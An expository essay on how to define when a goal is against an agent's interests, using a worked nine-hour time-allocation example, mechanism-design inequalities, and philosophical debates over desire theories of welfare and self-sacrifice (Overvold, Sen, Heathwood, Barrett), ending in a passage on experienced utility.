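# When a Goal Is Against an Agent's Interests: Definitions, Welfare Measures and Baselines

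## Goals, trade-offs and why the simple definitions fail

In decision theory and the philosophy of well-being, a goal is against an agent's interests when the agent is worse off because of it. A definition has to specify what "worse off" means. For example, a gambler who wants to win back last night's losses, or a doctor who works every weekend because they want never to disappoint a patient, may say that the desire harms them. An agent is anything that chooses among courses of action in order to bring something about, so a person, a firm or a committee can be one. A goal is something the agent aims at.

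An agent's interests seem to consist largely of its goals, which makes it difficult to define when a goal is against those interests. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, takes a person's interest in the singular to be "the harmonious advancement of all his interests in the plural". On this kind of view, advancing the suspect goal may itself be good for the person. Counting the goal among the person's interests therefore seems to guarantee a favourable verdict, and excluding it seems to guarantee an unfavourable one. A little mathematics shows that both are true under ordinary assumptions.

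### An agent with several goals

Decision theorists represent a goal by a function that gives each outcome a number for how well it satisfies the goal. The feasible set contains the outcomes that the agent can bring about with its time, money, skill and other means. Usually no feasible outcome is best for every goal at once. If one were, the agent would take it and nobody would ask which of its goals were bad for it.

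One outcome Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. The outcomes that no feasible alternative dominates form the Pareto frontier. An agent off the frontier could serve at least one goal better without serving any other worse. An agent on the frontier can serve one goal better only by serving another worse, so to choose a point there it needs some rate of exchange between goals. The simplest way to set one is to give each goal a weight, which fixes how much one unit of its satisfaction counts in the total.

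Whatever the agent chooses has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it gives up. James Buchanan uses the reader as an example in the preface to *Cost and Choice*. Someone who reads the preface could have read something else, thought in silence or written a little, and the opportunity cost of reading is the value they place on the most attractive of those. Buchanan adds that this value must remain speculative, because once the reader has chosen, they can no longer find out what the alternative was worth.

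It is too broad to define a goal as against an agent's interests whenever pursuing it sets back the agent's other goals. When goals draw on the same limited resources, every goal that receives a share meets this condition. Legal scholars had the same problem with the term "conflict of interest". Anne Peters, in *Conflict of interest as a cross-cutting problem of governance*, observes that judges, regulators and company directors have to weigh opposed interests as a normal part of their work. She argues that if every decision with several objectives counted as conflicted, hardly any setting would be free of conflict and the concept would explain nothing. She supports this point by citing Issacharoff's *Legal Responses to Conflicts of Interest* (2005), a chapter on how the law handles relationships such as that between attorney and client.

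Jean-Bernard Auby and Erhard Friedberg, who contribute to the same volume as Peters, prefer the broad notion. Friedberg objects that her distinction between a "conflict of interest" and merely "conflicting interests" does not help anyone understand the phenomenon. Peters concedes that her distinction excludes many situations, but she replies that under the broad notion, conflict of interest is everywhere in social life. She thinks it no coincidence that Friedberg ends up treating conflict of interest as largely a matter of perception, which nobody can eliminate. The case against a broad definition is even stronger for goals, because we already have a term for a goal that requires giving something up, and "against my interests" is supposed to mean something worse.

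### Nine hours for three goals

Let an agent have nine hours to divide among research, friendship and chess. Research and friendship each have weight 2, and chess has weight 1. The satisfaction of each goal is the square root of the hours it receives, so the first hour spent on anything does more good than the second. With r, f and c for the hours of research, friendship and chess:

total = 2√r + 2√f + √c, where r + f + c = 9

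At the best split, a little extra time must be worth the same wherever the agent spends it, since otherwise the agent could move some time and do better. Extra time is worth 1/√r per hour in research, 1/√f in friendship and 1/(2√c) in chess. These three are equal when research and friendship get the same number of hours and chess gets a quarter as many as either. The best split of nine hours is therefore 4 for research, 4 for friendship and 1 for chess, which gives a total worth of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. An agent that plays no chess does best with 4.5 hours each for research and friendship, which gives a total of 8.485.

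Every split that uses all nine hours is on the Pareto frontier. Even spending all nine on chess, which gives a total of only 3, is on the frontier, because any change that helps research or friendship takes time from chess. Pareto dominance therefore rules out only the splits that leave some hours unused in this example.

The opportunity cost of the hour of chess can be counted in two ways. If we compare whole days, the agent gets 9 and gives up 8.485. If we compare uses of the single hour, the agent gets 1 from chess and gives up 0.485, which is what the hour would have added to research and friendship together. The gain is 0.515 either way. Professional economists are also unsure how to do such calculations. When Ferraro and Taylor asked 199 of them a multiple-choice question about opportunity cost, only 21.6% gave the answer that counted as correct. Potter and Sanders (2012), in *Do Economists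 Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, defend the profession on the ground that the concept allows more than one method of accounting. For the question of interests, it is safer to argue from the gain, because it doesn't depend on which method we use.

### What the charge might be

Someone who tells this agent that chess is against its interests could mean that satisfying the goal, pursuing it, or merely having it is against its interests. These can affect the agent differently. If a cancelled meeting leaves an hour that only chess can fill, satisfying the goal doesn't require giving anything up, although pursuing it on a normal day does. A person who has given up playing but broods every evening about the games he is missing is worse off for having a goal that he neither satisfies nor pursues.

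Feinberg discusses a case from the philosopher Stanley Benn, who suggests that it may be in a child's interests for his parents to leave some of his desires unsatisfied, so that he does not come to desire the wrong thing habitually. Satisfying any one of those desires might be harmless, but Benn worries about the habit of wanting. Feinberg disputes what the case proves. He thinks moral education aims to give the child new wants, including a stake in having a good character, and does not simply serve the child's interests as they are or might become. Both philosophers still need to distinguish having a desire from satisfying it.

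The charge also varies in severity, from saying that the agent could have done better, to saying that it gained nothing, to saying that it suffered a net loss. To tell these apart, we need a welfare measure, the standard by which an outcome is better or worse for the agent, and a baseline, the situation we compare the outcome with. Net value is the outcome's value on the welfare measure minus the baseline's. The following table uses the total of all three goals as the welfare measure and the best day without chess as the baseline.

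| Hours of chess | Hours each for research and friendship | Total by all three goals | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 8.485 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | +0.515 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.660 | +0.175 |
| 3.56 | 2.72 | 8.485 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.893 | −0.592 |

Only the mild complaint applies to three hours of chess, because the agent would do better to play less but worse to give up the game altogether. The gain over playing no chess falls to zero at exactly 32/9 hours (about 3.56). Beyond that, the grave complaint applies, because the agent would be better off not playing at all. In ordinary speech people move from the mild complaint to the grave one without noticing, though the remedies differ. The verdicts also depend on the baseline. Compared with the best possible day, which totals 9, the same three-hour day has a net value of −0.340.

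### Two inequalities

In the table a net loss appears only where the agent plays far too much. That has nothing to do with square roots or with the particular weights. Pick any goal to test. For each outcome x, let T(x) be the total by all the agent's goals, g(x) the tested goal's weighted part of it, and O(x) the part that comes from the other goals, so that T(x) = O(x) + g(x). Let a be a feasible outcome with the highest T, and b a feasible outcome with the highest O. Then:

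T(a) ≥ T(b), because no feasible outcome has a higher T than a

O(a) ≤ O(b), because no feasible outcome has a higher O than b

The proof uses only the meaning of "highest". An agent that pursues the tested goal optimally never loses by doing so when all its goals are counted, including the tested one, and never gains when only the other goals are counted. In the nine-hour example, the difference is 9 − 8.485 = +0.515 counting all goals and 8 − 8.485 = −0.485 counting only the others.

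The two lines also combine. Write O + g for T in the all-goals line and rearrange, and the result is:

g(a) − g(b) ≥ O(b) − O(a) ≥ 0

So the loss to the other goals is at least zero and at most the gain to the tested goal. For chess the figures are 1, 0.485 and 0.

Economists and computer scientists know these inequalities from mechanism design, the study of rules for collective choice among self-interested parties. Players there correspond to goals here. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism selects the alternative with the highest sum of the players' valuations. Under the usual payment rule, each player then pays the total damage his participation does to the others, O(b) − O(a). Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* proves that no payment is ever negative and that, if valuations are never negative, no player's utility after paying is below zero. The lecture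 notes *Mechanisms with Payments* give the same proof and extend the mechanism to weighted sums of valuations, with player weights corresponding to the goal weights 2, 2 and 1. They also point out that valuations are comparable across players because money enters everyone's utility in the same way. Goals have no common currency, so the weights must make them comparable.

In a single-item auction, the easiest case to picture, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent has one free evening that it cannot split between its goals, and the evening is worth 5 for research, 4 for friendship and 1 for chess. If the agent spends it on research, the other goals lose 4 in total, because friendship was the best other use, and the agent as a whole is better off by 1 than if it had chosen friendship.

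Because the inequalities hold for any goal, the other-goals standard gives some odd results. If research is removed from the nine-hour example, the best split is 7.2 hours of friendship and 1.8 of chess, for a total of 6.708. In the full optimum, those two goals together reach only 5. Including research therefore lowers the total for the other goals by 1.708, about three and a half times the reduction caused by chess, yet research is one of the two goals that matter most to this agent. A definition that classed goals as against the agent's interests for reducing what the others achieve would apply most strongly to the most important ones. It would exempt only a goal that left the others as well served as before, such as a liking for the view from a road that the agent would have taken anyway. The lecture slides *The VCG Mechanism* describe the corresponding fact that players pay only if they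 are "pivotal", meaning that their participation changes the outcome for the rest.

Whether a goal counts as for or against an agent's interests therefore depends on whether the standard for those interests includes the goal being tested. Philosophers have debated the same question without formulas. Feinberg imagines a man, Jones, who gives his last cent to his political party, his child's education or the best doctor for his sick wife. The political philosopher Brian Barry ties a person's interests to that person's wants but excludes wants that are purely for the good of others. On an analysis of that kind, Jones acts on principle or from charity, and against his interest. Feinberg includes such wants if they are strong and stable enough to give the person a stake of his own in how the other fares, so a parent who spends his life savings on a child may be promoting his own interest. Feinberg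 and Barry can agree on every fact of the case, including how the gift affects the parent's comfort and security, and still disagree about which wants count toward his interests.

Feinberg does accept that some acts done from principle or charity can be against the actor's interests on balance. His account allows this only because he first distinguishes wants that create a stake from wants that do not. That distinction has to rest on something other than the strength of the want. In his example, few football fans with no money on the match have a stake in their team's victory, however intensely they desire it.

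### What the inequalities assume

The all-goals inequality assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. An agent that plays five hours of chess loses 0.592 by its own total, as the table shows. The excess, or whatever drives the agent to it, is to blame, since pursuing the same goal for one hour brings a gain. The other-goals inequality is more robust, because it holds however badly the agent manages its chess, as long as the comparison is with the best possible day for research and friendship. But if the agent would in fact have spent the hour idle had it not played chess, playing did not set back its other goals.

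Both inequalities also assume a fixed feasible set, meaning that the agent has the same options whether or not it has the tested goal. *The VCG Mechanism* lists a matching condition for players, that removing a player must never enlarge the set of possible choices. Suppose an agent with the chess goal loses an hour a day to thoughts about openings, whether it plays or not. With the remaining eight hours it can reach a total of at most 8.485, exactly what an agent without the goal gets from nine. If the distraction takes any longer, the agent suffers a net loss by the standard of all its goals, however well it plans. But if the prospect of a game gets the agent out of bed two hours earlier, the best split of eleven hours gives research and friendship 4.89 hours each. Their combined total is then 8.844, compared with 8.485 without chess.

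Both inequalities still hold, however, if a hobby is merely useful for the other goals. If an hour of chess clears the agent's head for research, an agent that cared only about research and friendship would play that hour too, so the best day for those goals already includes the chess.

A related condition concerns the zero point of the scale. The slides require that no player put a negative value on a choice made without him, and Nisan notes that the usual payment rule does not fit many situations with negative valuations. The awkward goals are those that outcomes mostly frustrate, such as the wish never to make a mistake. Suppose that the agent minds every hour of chess short of four, so that chess contributes √c − 2 to the total instead of √c. The best split is still 4, 4 and 1, and pursuing the goal still beats neglecting it by 0.515. But the total is now 7, compared with 8.485 for an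 agent without the goal. Anyone who has such a goal gains by pursuing it but may still be worse off for having it, if totals with and without the goal can be compared at all.

The goals must also stay fixed. If regular play raises the weight of chess from 1 to 3, the agent will eventually play for about 4.8 of its nine hours. This is optimal under the new weights, but under the old ones the day is worth about 8.00, less than a day with no chess. The inequalities hold under each set of weights for the choices made with that set, but they don't determine which set should be used to evaluate the day.

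Finally, other people must not react to the agent's having the goal. If a landlord learns that a tenant wants above all to live next to the chess club, he can raise the rent, and the tenant then faces worse options because of what he wants. The feasible set again varies with the goal, but here it changes because of another person's decision.

These exceptions matter because they allow a goal to be a net loss even by a standard that includes that goal. But each depends on a particular mechanism, and an agent with none of these mechanisms can still wonder whether one of its goals is bad for it.

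### What a definition would have to supply

A definition that is neither circular nor empty needs a standard that does not come from the goal being tested or from the choice that goal produced. If whatever an agent freely chooses counts as best for it, no free and informed choice can be against its interests, and self-sacrifice becomes impossible by definition. Feinberg's starting point is circular in a subtler way. He writes that a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. He admits in a footnote that this is strictly speaking circular, because one would probably need to know what an interest is to know what counts as gain or loss. He still defends the formula as useful, because the word "stake", borrowed from betting, brings out the link between interests and risk. That defence is fair when everyone already knows what the person's interests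 are, but it does not help someone trying to find out whether chess is one of them.

The standard must also be the agent's own. Barry distinguishes "want-regarding" concepts, which can be analysed entirely in terms of the wants people happen to have, from "ideal-regarding" ones, which refer to what would be best for people whatever they want. Feinberg considers a man who is dishonest, cold-hearted and vain, prospers by it, and does not want to change. On an ideal-regarding theory, reform would be in his interest. Feinberg replies that reform would be a good thing but not good for him, unless he already cared about his character or reform served his other aims. Even someone who doubts this can accept that if the standard has no basis in the agent, "against its interests" comes to mean "against what others approve of". That basis need not be a present want, however. Feinberg himself counts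 health among a person's interests even if the person does not want it, because it is a means to nearly everything else people aim at.

The standard must also be able to show either a gain or a loss. The total of all goals fails this test because it can never show a loss for an agent that meets the assumptions, and the total of the other goals fails because it can never show a gain. The law avoids this problem in a way that a single agent cannot. For Peters, a conflict of interest arises only when someone decides on behalf of another person and owes that person loyalty. An interest is improper only in a context where it has no reasonable connection with the decision at hand, so an official's wish for more money is proper when she negotiates her salary but improper when she awards a contract. The duty to the client or the public provides a standard that is independent of the official's own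 wishes and can count for or against them. An agent that divides nine hours among its own goals acts for nobody else and owes no such duty, so it would have to find an equally independent standard among its own concerns.

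## Self-sacrifice and the theory that welfare is getting what one wants

An agent's own wants are the obvious candidate for such a standard. According to the desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The theory needs no list of approved goods, so the standard is clearly the agent's own. Critics object that if the theory were true, nobody could knowingly act against their own interests. They usually argue from self-sacrifice, where a person knowingly gives up a great deal for someone else. If the desire theory cannot describe that person's loss, we probably cannot use it to decide whether chess is bad for a chess player.

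### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, gave the complaint its best-known form. He was writing against philosophers who identified a person's self-interest with what that person most wants to do, all things considered. Richard Brandt, for instance, had counted the desires that a person would have after taking in all the available information and keeping it vividly in mind. The argument has five steps:

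1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, the agent knows what it will cost, and some available alternative would have been better for the agent.
2. When an agent acts voluntarily, the act is what he most wants to do.
3. If he is also fully informed, it is what he most wants to do with full information.
4. According to the theory, what he most wants to do with full information is best for him.
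5. So no alternative would have been better for him, and the act is not a self-sacrifice.

The argument covers every voluntary and informed act, whatever its aim. If the theory is true, no goal that an agent pursues willingly and with full information can be against that agent's interests. The all-goals inequality led to a similar conclusion in the nine-hour example, but only for an agent that divides its time perfectly. This argument doesn't require that skill, because under the theory an agent's informed choice determines what is best for it.

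People often act from duty when they would not say they wanted to. Overvold deals with this in a note by using "want" for any motivational factor, so that someone who acts from duty wants to do their duty. This makes step 2 hard to deny but step 4 harder to defend. It is plausible that getting what one wants is good for one if wanting means something like longing or enthusiasm, but much less plausible if it covers everything that can move a person to act.

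Overvold's example is a father of modest means who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes the death look like an accident, and all four sons finish college and lead happy lives. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood, 2011) adds that if he had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time, got over it and had a long and satisfying life, while his sons would have done a little less well. He knows all this and still prefers to die. The theory being criticized implies that the short life is better for him, because he prefers it with full information, and therefore that he gave up nothing. Yet it seems obvious that he gave up a good life for his sons.

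A sacrifice here must be a net loss. Suppose someone gives money to charity, but guilt would have left him worse off if he had kept it. Heathwood does not count the gift as a sacrifice, though he thinks the giver may still deserve praise. Overvold adds that people presumably use the word only for very great losses, but his argument works for losses of any size. It can therefore apply to goals that are only mildly against an agent's interests.

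Brandt came to accept the criticism, conceding in 1982 that self-interest and self-sacrifice can differ only if he has some desires that it is not in his self-interest to satisfy. Others still defend theories of the kind he gave up, including Fumagalli (2025) in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

### Sen on egoism by definition

Three years before Overvold, Sen made a similar charge against his fellow economists in *Rational Fools* (1977). In the theory of revealed preference, someone who chooses x over y reveals a preference for x. Economists define the person's utility as a number that is higher for the preferred option, so anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Sen calls this "definitional egoism" and notes that Joseph Butler had already argued against the idea in sermons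 published in 1726.

Sen admits that revealed preference still has some content, since a person who picks x over y and then promptly does the reverse is either inconsistent or has changed preferences. But consistency concerns only how choices fit together, and a perfectly consistent person could be ruining himself. Sen objects that economists who equate choice with welfare assume too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare is only one. He also objects that they neglect other evidence about people's welfare.

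*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists Sen's three types of motive as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy makes a person's own welfare depend on how someone else fares. Someone who acts from commitment is prepared to choose what he expects to be worse for himself than an available alternative. A father who would be miserable for years if his sons missed college acts partly from sympathy when he pays for their education. The father in Overvold's example would have recovered and lived well, so he acts from commitment.

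Commitment explains why choice is poor evidence of welfare, but it cannot replace a welfare measure, because to recognise an act of commitment we must already know what would have been better for the agent. A desire theorist therefore has to find a flaw in Overvold's argument or revise the theory.

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, identifies four assumptions behind the argument: that every desire counts toward welfare, that altruistic acts always spring from desires, that it is always best to satisfy one's present desires as fully as possible, and that desires motivate in proportion to their strength. Rejecting any of them blocks the conclusion. The quickest reply is that moral beliefs can motivate people without any desire. But, as Heathwood observes, the desire theory would then depend on a disputed view of motivation. This reply would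 also leave some sacrifices unexplained. Mariqueo-Russell imagines someone who gives their life for a loved one while knowing that the loved one will go on to do great harm. The rescue goes against that person's moral beliefs, so a desire seems to motivate it.

### Which desires count

Overvold himself gave up the assumption that every desire counts. He proposed that an act is in an agent's self-interest if the agent would most want to do it when fully informed and moved only by desires that essentially involve him. These are rational desires for things that logically could be the case at a given time only if he existed then. The sons can attend college whether or not their father exists, so his desire that they attend does not count. His desires about his own future still count, and they favour the long life. If the sons' success would have made the father happy, Overvold can still take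 that into account, because the father's desire for his own happiness essentially involves him.

The restriction excludes too much, including a parent's desire that her children flourish and a fan's desire that the team win. Heathwood thinks that if a fan badly wants the team to win and it does, the night went well for the fan in at least that respect. (Feinberg, who denied that most fans have a stake in the result, would disagree.) The restriction also lets in desires it should exclude, such as the desire to do one's duty. Nobody can do their duty without existing, so this desire counts toward self-interest, and satisfying it counts as a benefit even when doing so harms the person terribly. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, takes this objection from the philosopher J. David Velleman. It would also apply to the father if he described his aim as doing his duty by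 his sons.

Brandt (1991) also found Overvold's repair counterintuitive. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, he rejected the whole desire theory, partly because we do not think an event worthwhile for someone who does not like it when it happens. He also required, as Overvold had not, that a self-sacrificing agent believe the act benefits someone else. On Brandt's view, a person who knowingly ruins his own week for the sake of chess may act against his interests, but he does not sacrifice himself.

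Overvold's difficulty is part of what philosophers, following Stephen Darwall, call the scope problem, which is that people want many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a traveller meets a stranger on a train and comes to want the stranger's illness cured. If the stranger recovers and the traveller never hears of it, few people would say that the traveller is better off. A desire theorist can insist that he is. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) defends a theory of this kind, in which every desire counts. Barrett considers this unacceptable and proposes a new way to limit which desires count.

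Philosophers normally describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds a target, the person for whose sake one has the desire. He writes the relation as D(A, x, s, t), which means that agent A desires that x be the case, with strength s, for the sake of t. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own, and the two desires can otherwise be identical. On Barrett's theory, something is good for a person to the extent that he desires it for his own sake. Overvold's father presumably wants college for his sons' sake, so their education doesn't make up for the life he loses. But a parent can want a child to do well partly for the parent's own sake, so Barrett can allow that the child's success benefits the parent.

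This would be circular if wanting something for a person's sake meant wanting it because it is good for that person. Barrett replies with the example of a parent who tells an adult child that the child is very well off but lives badly, and that the parent wants the child to be virtuous, for the child's sake, even if that lowers the child's welfare somewhat. If what the parent says makes sense, "for your sake" cannot mean "because it would raise your welfare". The reply works for desires about other people, as in all of Barrett's examples against this charge, but the theory uses only desires for one's own sake. A person could presumably want to be virtuous for his own sake without thinking that virtue would raise his welfare. Barrett's theory implies that becoming virtuous would benefit him anyway, and Barrett accepts this.

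Both restrictions allow for the father's loss, and both build the standard from the agent's own desires. They are much less helpful in the chess player's case. Suppose he wants to play chess, do research and spend time with friends, all for his own sake, and each desire is about what he does. Then all of his desires count. If he is fully informed and his desires are rational, whatever he most wants to do is in his self-interest by Overvold's definition. On Barrett's theory, he cannot lose by playing as long as he divides his time well. A goal that the restrictions exclude, such as a wish to help strangers, adds nothing to the total, so by the other-goals inequality the agent can never gain by pursuing it, compared with the day that best serves his other goals.

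Barrett separates the scope problem from the problem of worthless desires, such as wanting to spend one's days counting blades of grass or wanting exactly 92 friends. These desires may well concern the agent and be for his own sake, but satisfying them seems to do him no good. Someone who thinks that chess is against a player's interests is objecting either that the desire to play is worthless or that the player had better options.

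### Counting the desires within each life

Heathwood keeps every desire and changes how the theory compares lives. He calls the theory that Overvold attacked Idealized Life Preferentism. According to it, one life is better for a person than another if the person, when fully informed, prefers it. According to his own alternative, Desire Satisfactionism, one life is better than another if it contains a greater balance of desire satisfaction over frustration. Satisfaction here is not a feeling. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens. We can write the measure as:

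balance = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

The desires are those the person has during the life in question, including ones he does not have yet. Sen had seen that this matters. He remarks in a footnote, crediting Parfit, that definitional egoism forces us to define a person's future interests by how the person assesses them today, though he may assess them differently later.

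Some invented numbers illustrate the father's loss. His wish for his sons' education has a strength of 10, and the frustrations of his last moments come to 2, so the short life has a balance of 8. In the long life the wish goes unfulfilled, which subtracts 10, but thirty further years each add a surplus of 1, so the balance is 20. The father still prefers the short life, because at the moment of choice he most wants college for his sons. He can therefore knowingly and voluntarily choose what is worse for him.

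A defender of Overvold might reply that anyone who vividly understood that one life contained more satisfaction would prefer it. Heathwood gives two counterexamples. In the first, a person knows vividly that going to the dentist would satisfy his desires better in the long run, but still doesn't want to go. He may be irrational, but more information would not necessarily change his mind. In the second, which involves no weakness of will, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two futures. In one, she lives in decadence, as she wants to, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and wishes she did not have to, while everyone else flourishes. In neither future does she want others to be well off. The decadent life would therefore satisfy her desires far better, but she chooses toil because she is benevolent now.

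The example has to be strange. If the Samaritan stayed benevolent in both futures, the misery of others would frustrate her desires in the first and their flourishing would satisfy her desires in the second, so the comparison could come out the other way.

Heathwood also gives reasons for this version that don't depend on self-sacrifice. Preferences about whole lives change over time, so if they determined how good a life was, the same life could be good overall by this year's preferences and bad overall by next year's. The balance of satisfaction within a life doesn't change this way. His version also accounts for simple mistakes without appealing to what the agent would want if better informed. Someone who goes cycling and is caught in the rain gets what he wanted when he set out, but he then wants very strongly to be somewhere else.

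Most of the father's loss comes later, in the years he does not live. Heathwood therefore tests the theory on a case where the loss would come during the act. Alice badly wants to go to a disco on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She knows what she is missing and stays all evening. It seems to follow that she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco, that she therefore gets more satisfaction there, and that she makes no sacrifice.

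Heathwood finds a fallacy in the step from her stronger desire to her greater satisfaction. The desires she has at the soup kitchen tell us how satisfied she is there. To find out how satisfied she would have been at the disco, we need the desires she would have had at the disco. She might have come to want to go on dancing with her partner or to hear the song that was playing, and her wish to be at the soup kitchen might have faded. The strengths in this table are invented:

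| Where Alice spends the evening | Desire to be at the soup kitchen | Desire to be at the disco | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup kitchen | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Disco | 2 | 8 | +6 |

While Alice is at the soup kitchen, she wants to be there more than anywhere else, but her evening is still a sacrifice because she would have had a better one at the disco. A critic can rule this out by stipulating that, in either place, her desire to be at the soup kitchen would have had a strength of 6 and her desire to be at the disco a strength of 4, which gives the disco a balance of −2. But then she would have spent the evening at the disco wishing she were somewhere else. Heathwood replies that it is no longer very intuitive that she is worse off at the soup kitchen, though she may still deserve admiration for going.

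Desire Satisfactionism partly meets the demand for an independent standard, because present preference no longer determines what is best. But the goal being tested still counts in its own favour in any life that contains it. The standard is still the agent's own, though partly in a looser sense, since the agent has some of the desires only later or only in a life it does not choose. The standard can show a loss for an informed agent if the agent's desires change or the agent dies. Neither condition applies to the agent with nine hours. Its three goals keep their weights however it spends the day, so a measure that simply adds up their satisfaction is the same as the total of all goals and gives the same result for chess. The theory also favours creating desires that are easy to satisfy, as Parfit argued with the case of an addict who has an unlimited supply of his drug.

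### Attraction and motivation

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) describes a sacrifice that Heathwood's 2011 theory does not capture. In this case, called Pig Slice, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say that you couldn't eat another thing and let your friend have it. You go on craving it all evening, but you remain glad of your choice in the sense that you would make it again, because you think it was the selfless thing to do. You did what you most wanted to do, and you lose no important future satisfactions. It still seems you would have been better off with the pizza. This case is harder to dismiss than Alice's evening because your craving persists.

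Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of "desire". A person has a behavioural desire for something if he is disposed to act so as to get it. He has a desire in the genuine-attraction sense if the thing appeals to him and he feels some enthusiasm for it. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a country walk after a morning's work when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. He goes to comfort the man with a sinking heart, and would say afterwards that he had not wanted to go. That would be true in the genuine-attraction sense, even though in the behavioural sense he wanted to go more than he wanted the walk.

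Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters for welfare. Giving the pizza away satisfied a behavioural desire but frustrated a craving, so it left you worse off. Distinguishing the two kinds of desire removes the ambiguity in Overvold's argument, because step 2 is true of behavioural desire, while step 4 is plausible only for attraction. Altruism can still benefit the altruist. You may be attracted by the prospect of a friend's pleasure and repelled by the thought of taking the last slice, and if these feelings are strong enough, giving the slice away is in your interest.

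The distinction also helps with goals that concern only the agent. Heathwood describes a smoker who resists intense cravings for a month because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. He then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. Throughout the month he did what he most wanted to do in the behavioural sense, but the month was bad for him and he gained nothing from it. In another case, borrowed from Fred Feldman, a museum visitor named Lois overhears someone remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she comes to want not to be eaten by one. She would give up almost anything else she wants that day to satisfy this desire. If we measured the strength of desires by such choices, overhearing the remark would have benefited her enormously.

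If welfare is measured by attraction, the agent in the nine-hour example can gain or lose by playing chess. Suppose that it chooses with weights 2, 2 and 1, as before, and so plays chess for one hour. Research and friendship attract it with the same weights of 2, but chess has an attraction weight of w instead of 1. The hour of chess reduces the welfare from research and friendship by a total of 0.485 and adds w. The agent therefore gains by playing if w is above 0.485. If w is lower, the agent loses, even though it knows all the facts and divides its time perfectly by the weights it acts on.

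This reply comes closer than the others to meeting the three requirements. Attraction differs from choice, belongs to the agent, and allows for both gains and losses. But the more a goal attracts an agent, the more the theory counts achieving it as good for the agent. A gambler who longs to win back last night's losses may find that goal far more attractive than anything else, and the theory then gives that longing its full weight.

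Mariqueo-Russell doubts the distinction because a desire can lose its appeal and regain it while remaining a desire for the same thing, which suggests one state with two components. This does the theory little damage, since Heathwood says he could equally well speak of one state with two magnitudes, its influence on the will and its intensity. Two other objections are more serious. People with mild anhedonia, a reduced capacity for interest or pleasure, may pursue things without enthusiasm, and it is hard to believe that none of those pursuits matters to their welfare. And a parent may feel real enthusiasm for a sacrifice that saves a child. Heathwood can point to the satisfactions the parent will miss if the parent dies, but if the parent lives on, poorer but still enthusiastic, he has to say there may have been no sacrifice.

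Heathwood considers an extreme case of the unenthusiastic agent, a being that excels at chess and aims to win but finds nothing appealing. He concludes that winning does not benefit it and compares it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He suggests that such a being can do well or badly only in the sense that a car can, as when we say that failing to change the oil is bad for the car. Firms and committees also have goals and make choices, but presumably things appeal only to their members and not to the firm or committee itself. If Heathwood is right, no goal can be against a firm's interests in the sense that matters morally, and a definition for agents in general would need some other measure.

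Mariqueo-Russell separates desire from choice by denying that desires motivate in proportion to their strength. Someone who hands out leaflets about air pollution on a sunny day may feel that he is frustrating stronger desires than he is satisfying. On this account he is right, because a weaker desire has moved him more than the stronger ones did. The loss happens while he is handing out the leaflets, so there is no need to look for it in later years or in the desires he would have had if he had gone to the park instead. Severe depression provides independent support for this view. Mariqueo-Russell cites a man who underwent electroshock therapy in the hope of attending his son's wedding and then could not get out of bed on the day. This broke his heart, which would be hard to explain if he had stopped wanting to go.

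Both accounts need a way to tell how strong a desire is when choices do not reveal it. Barrett notes that economists tend to derive strengths from preferences over lotteries, in which the options have known probabilities. If they infer those preferences from choices, disproportionate motivation would distort the results in the same way. Barrett prefers to treat strength as a basic psychological fact, but this doesn't tell us how to measure it. Heathwood concedes that attraction is harder to measure than behavioural desire, but replies that ease of measurement is no evidence that a theory of welfare is true. That reply is fair, but it doesn't help someone who plays chess every evening and says he would rather see his friends to find out whether w is above or below 0.485.

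## Choosing a measure of welfare that does not follow from choice

If a man plays chess every evening but says he would rather see his friends, his behavior and his words are conflicting evidence about his welfare. Suppose he spends five of the nine hours in the earlier example on chess because he cannot stop once he has started. By the original weights, he would have done better not to play at all, but someone who knew only how he spends his time would have no reason to give chess a weight of 1. Philosophers and economists have proposed several measures of welfare that are not based on a person's choices, and each implies a different account of what is wrong with his evenings.

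### How the hours feel

Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" for pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it for the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the first experienced utility and the second decision utility. They illustrate the difference with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility, even though the one that shocks him has much lower experienced utility.

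The basic quantity in this approach is instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels. It has a natural zero, the feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues prove that, under three main conditions, we should rank stretches of life by adding up their moments:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and is zero for a neutral moment. The conditions are that adding a neutral period changes nothing, that improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. The order of the moments therefore does not matter, so an hour of misery counts the same at the start of an evening as at the end.

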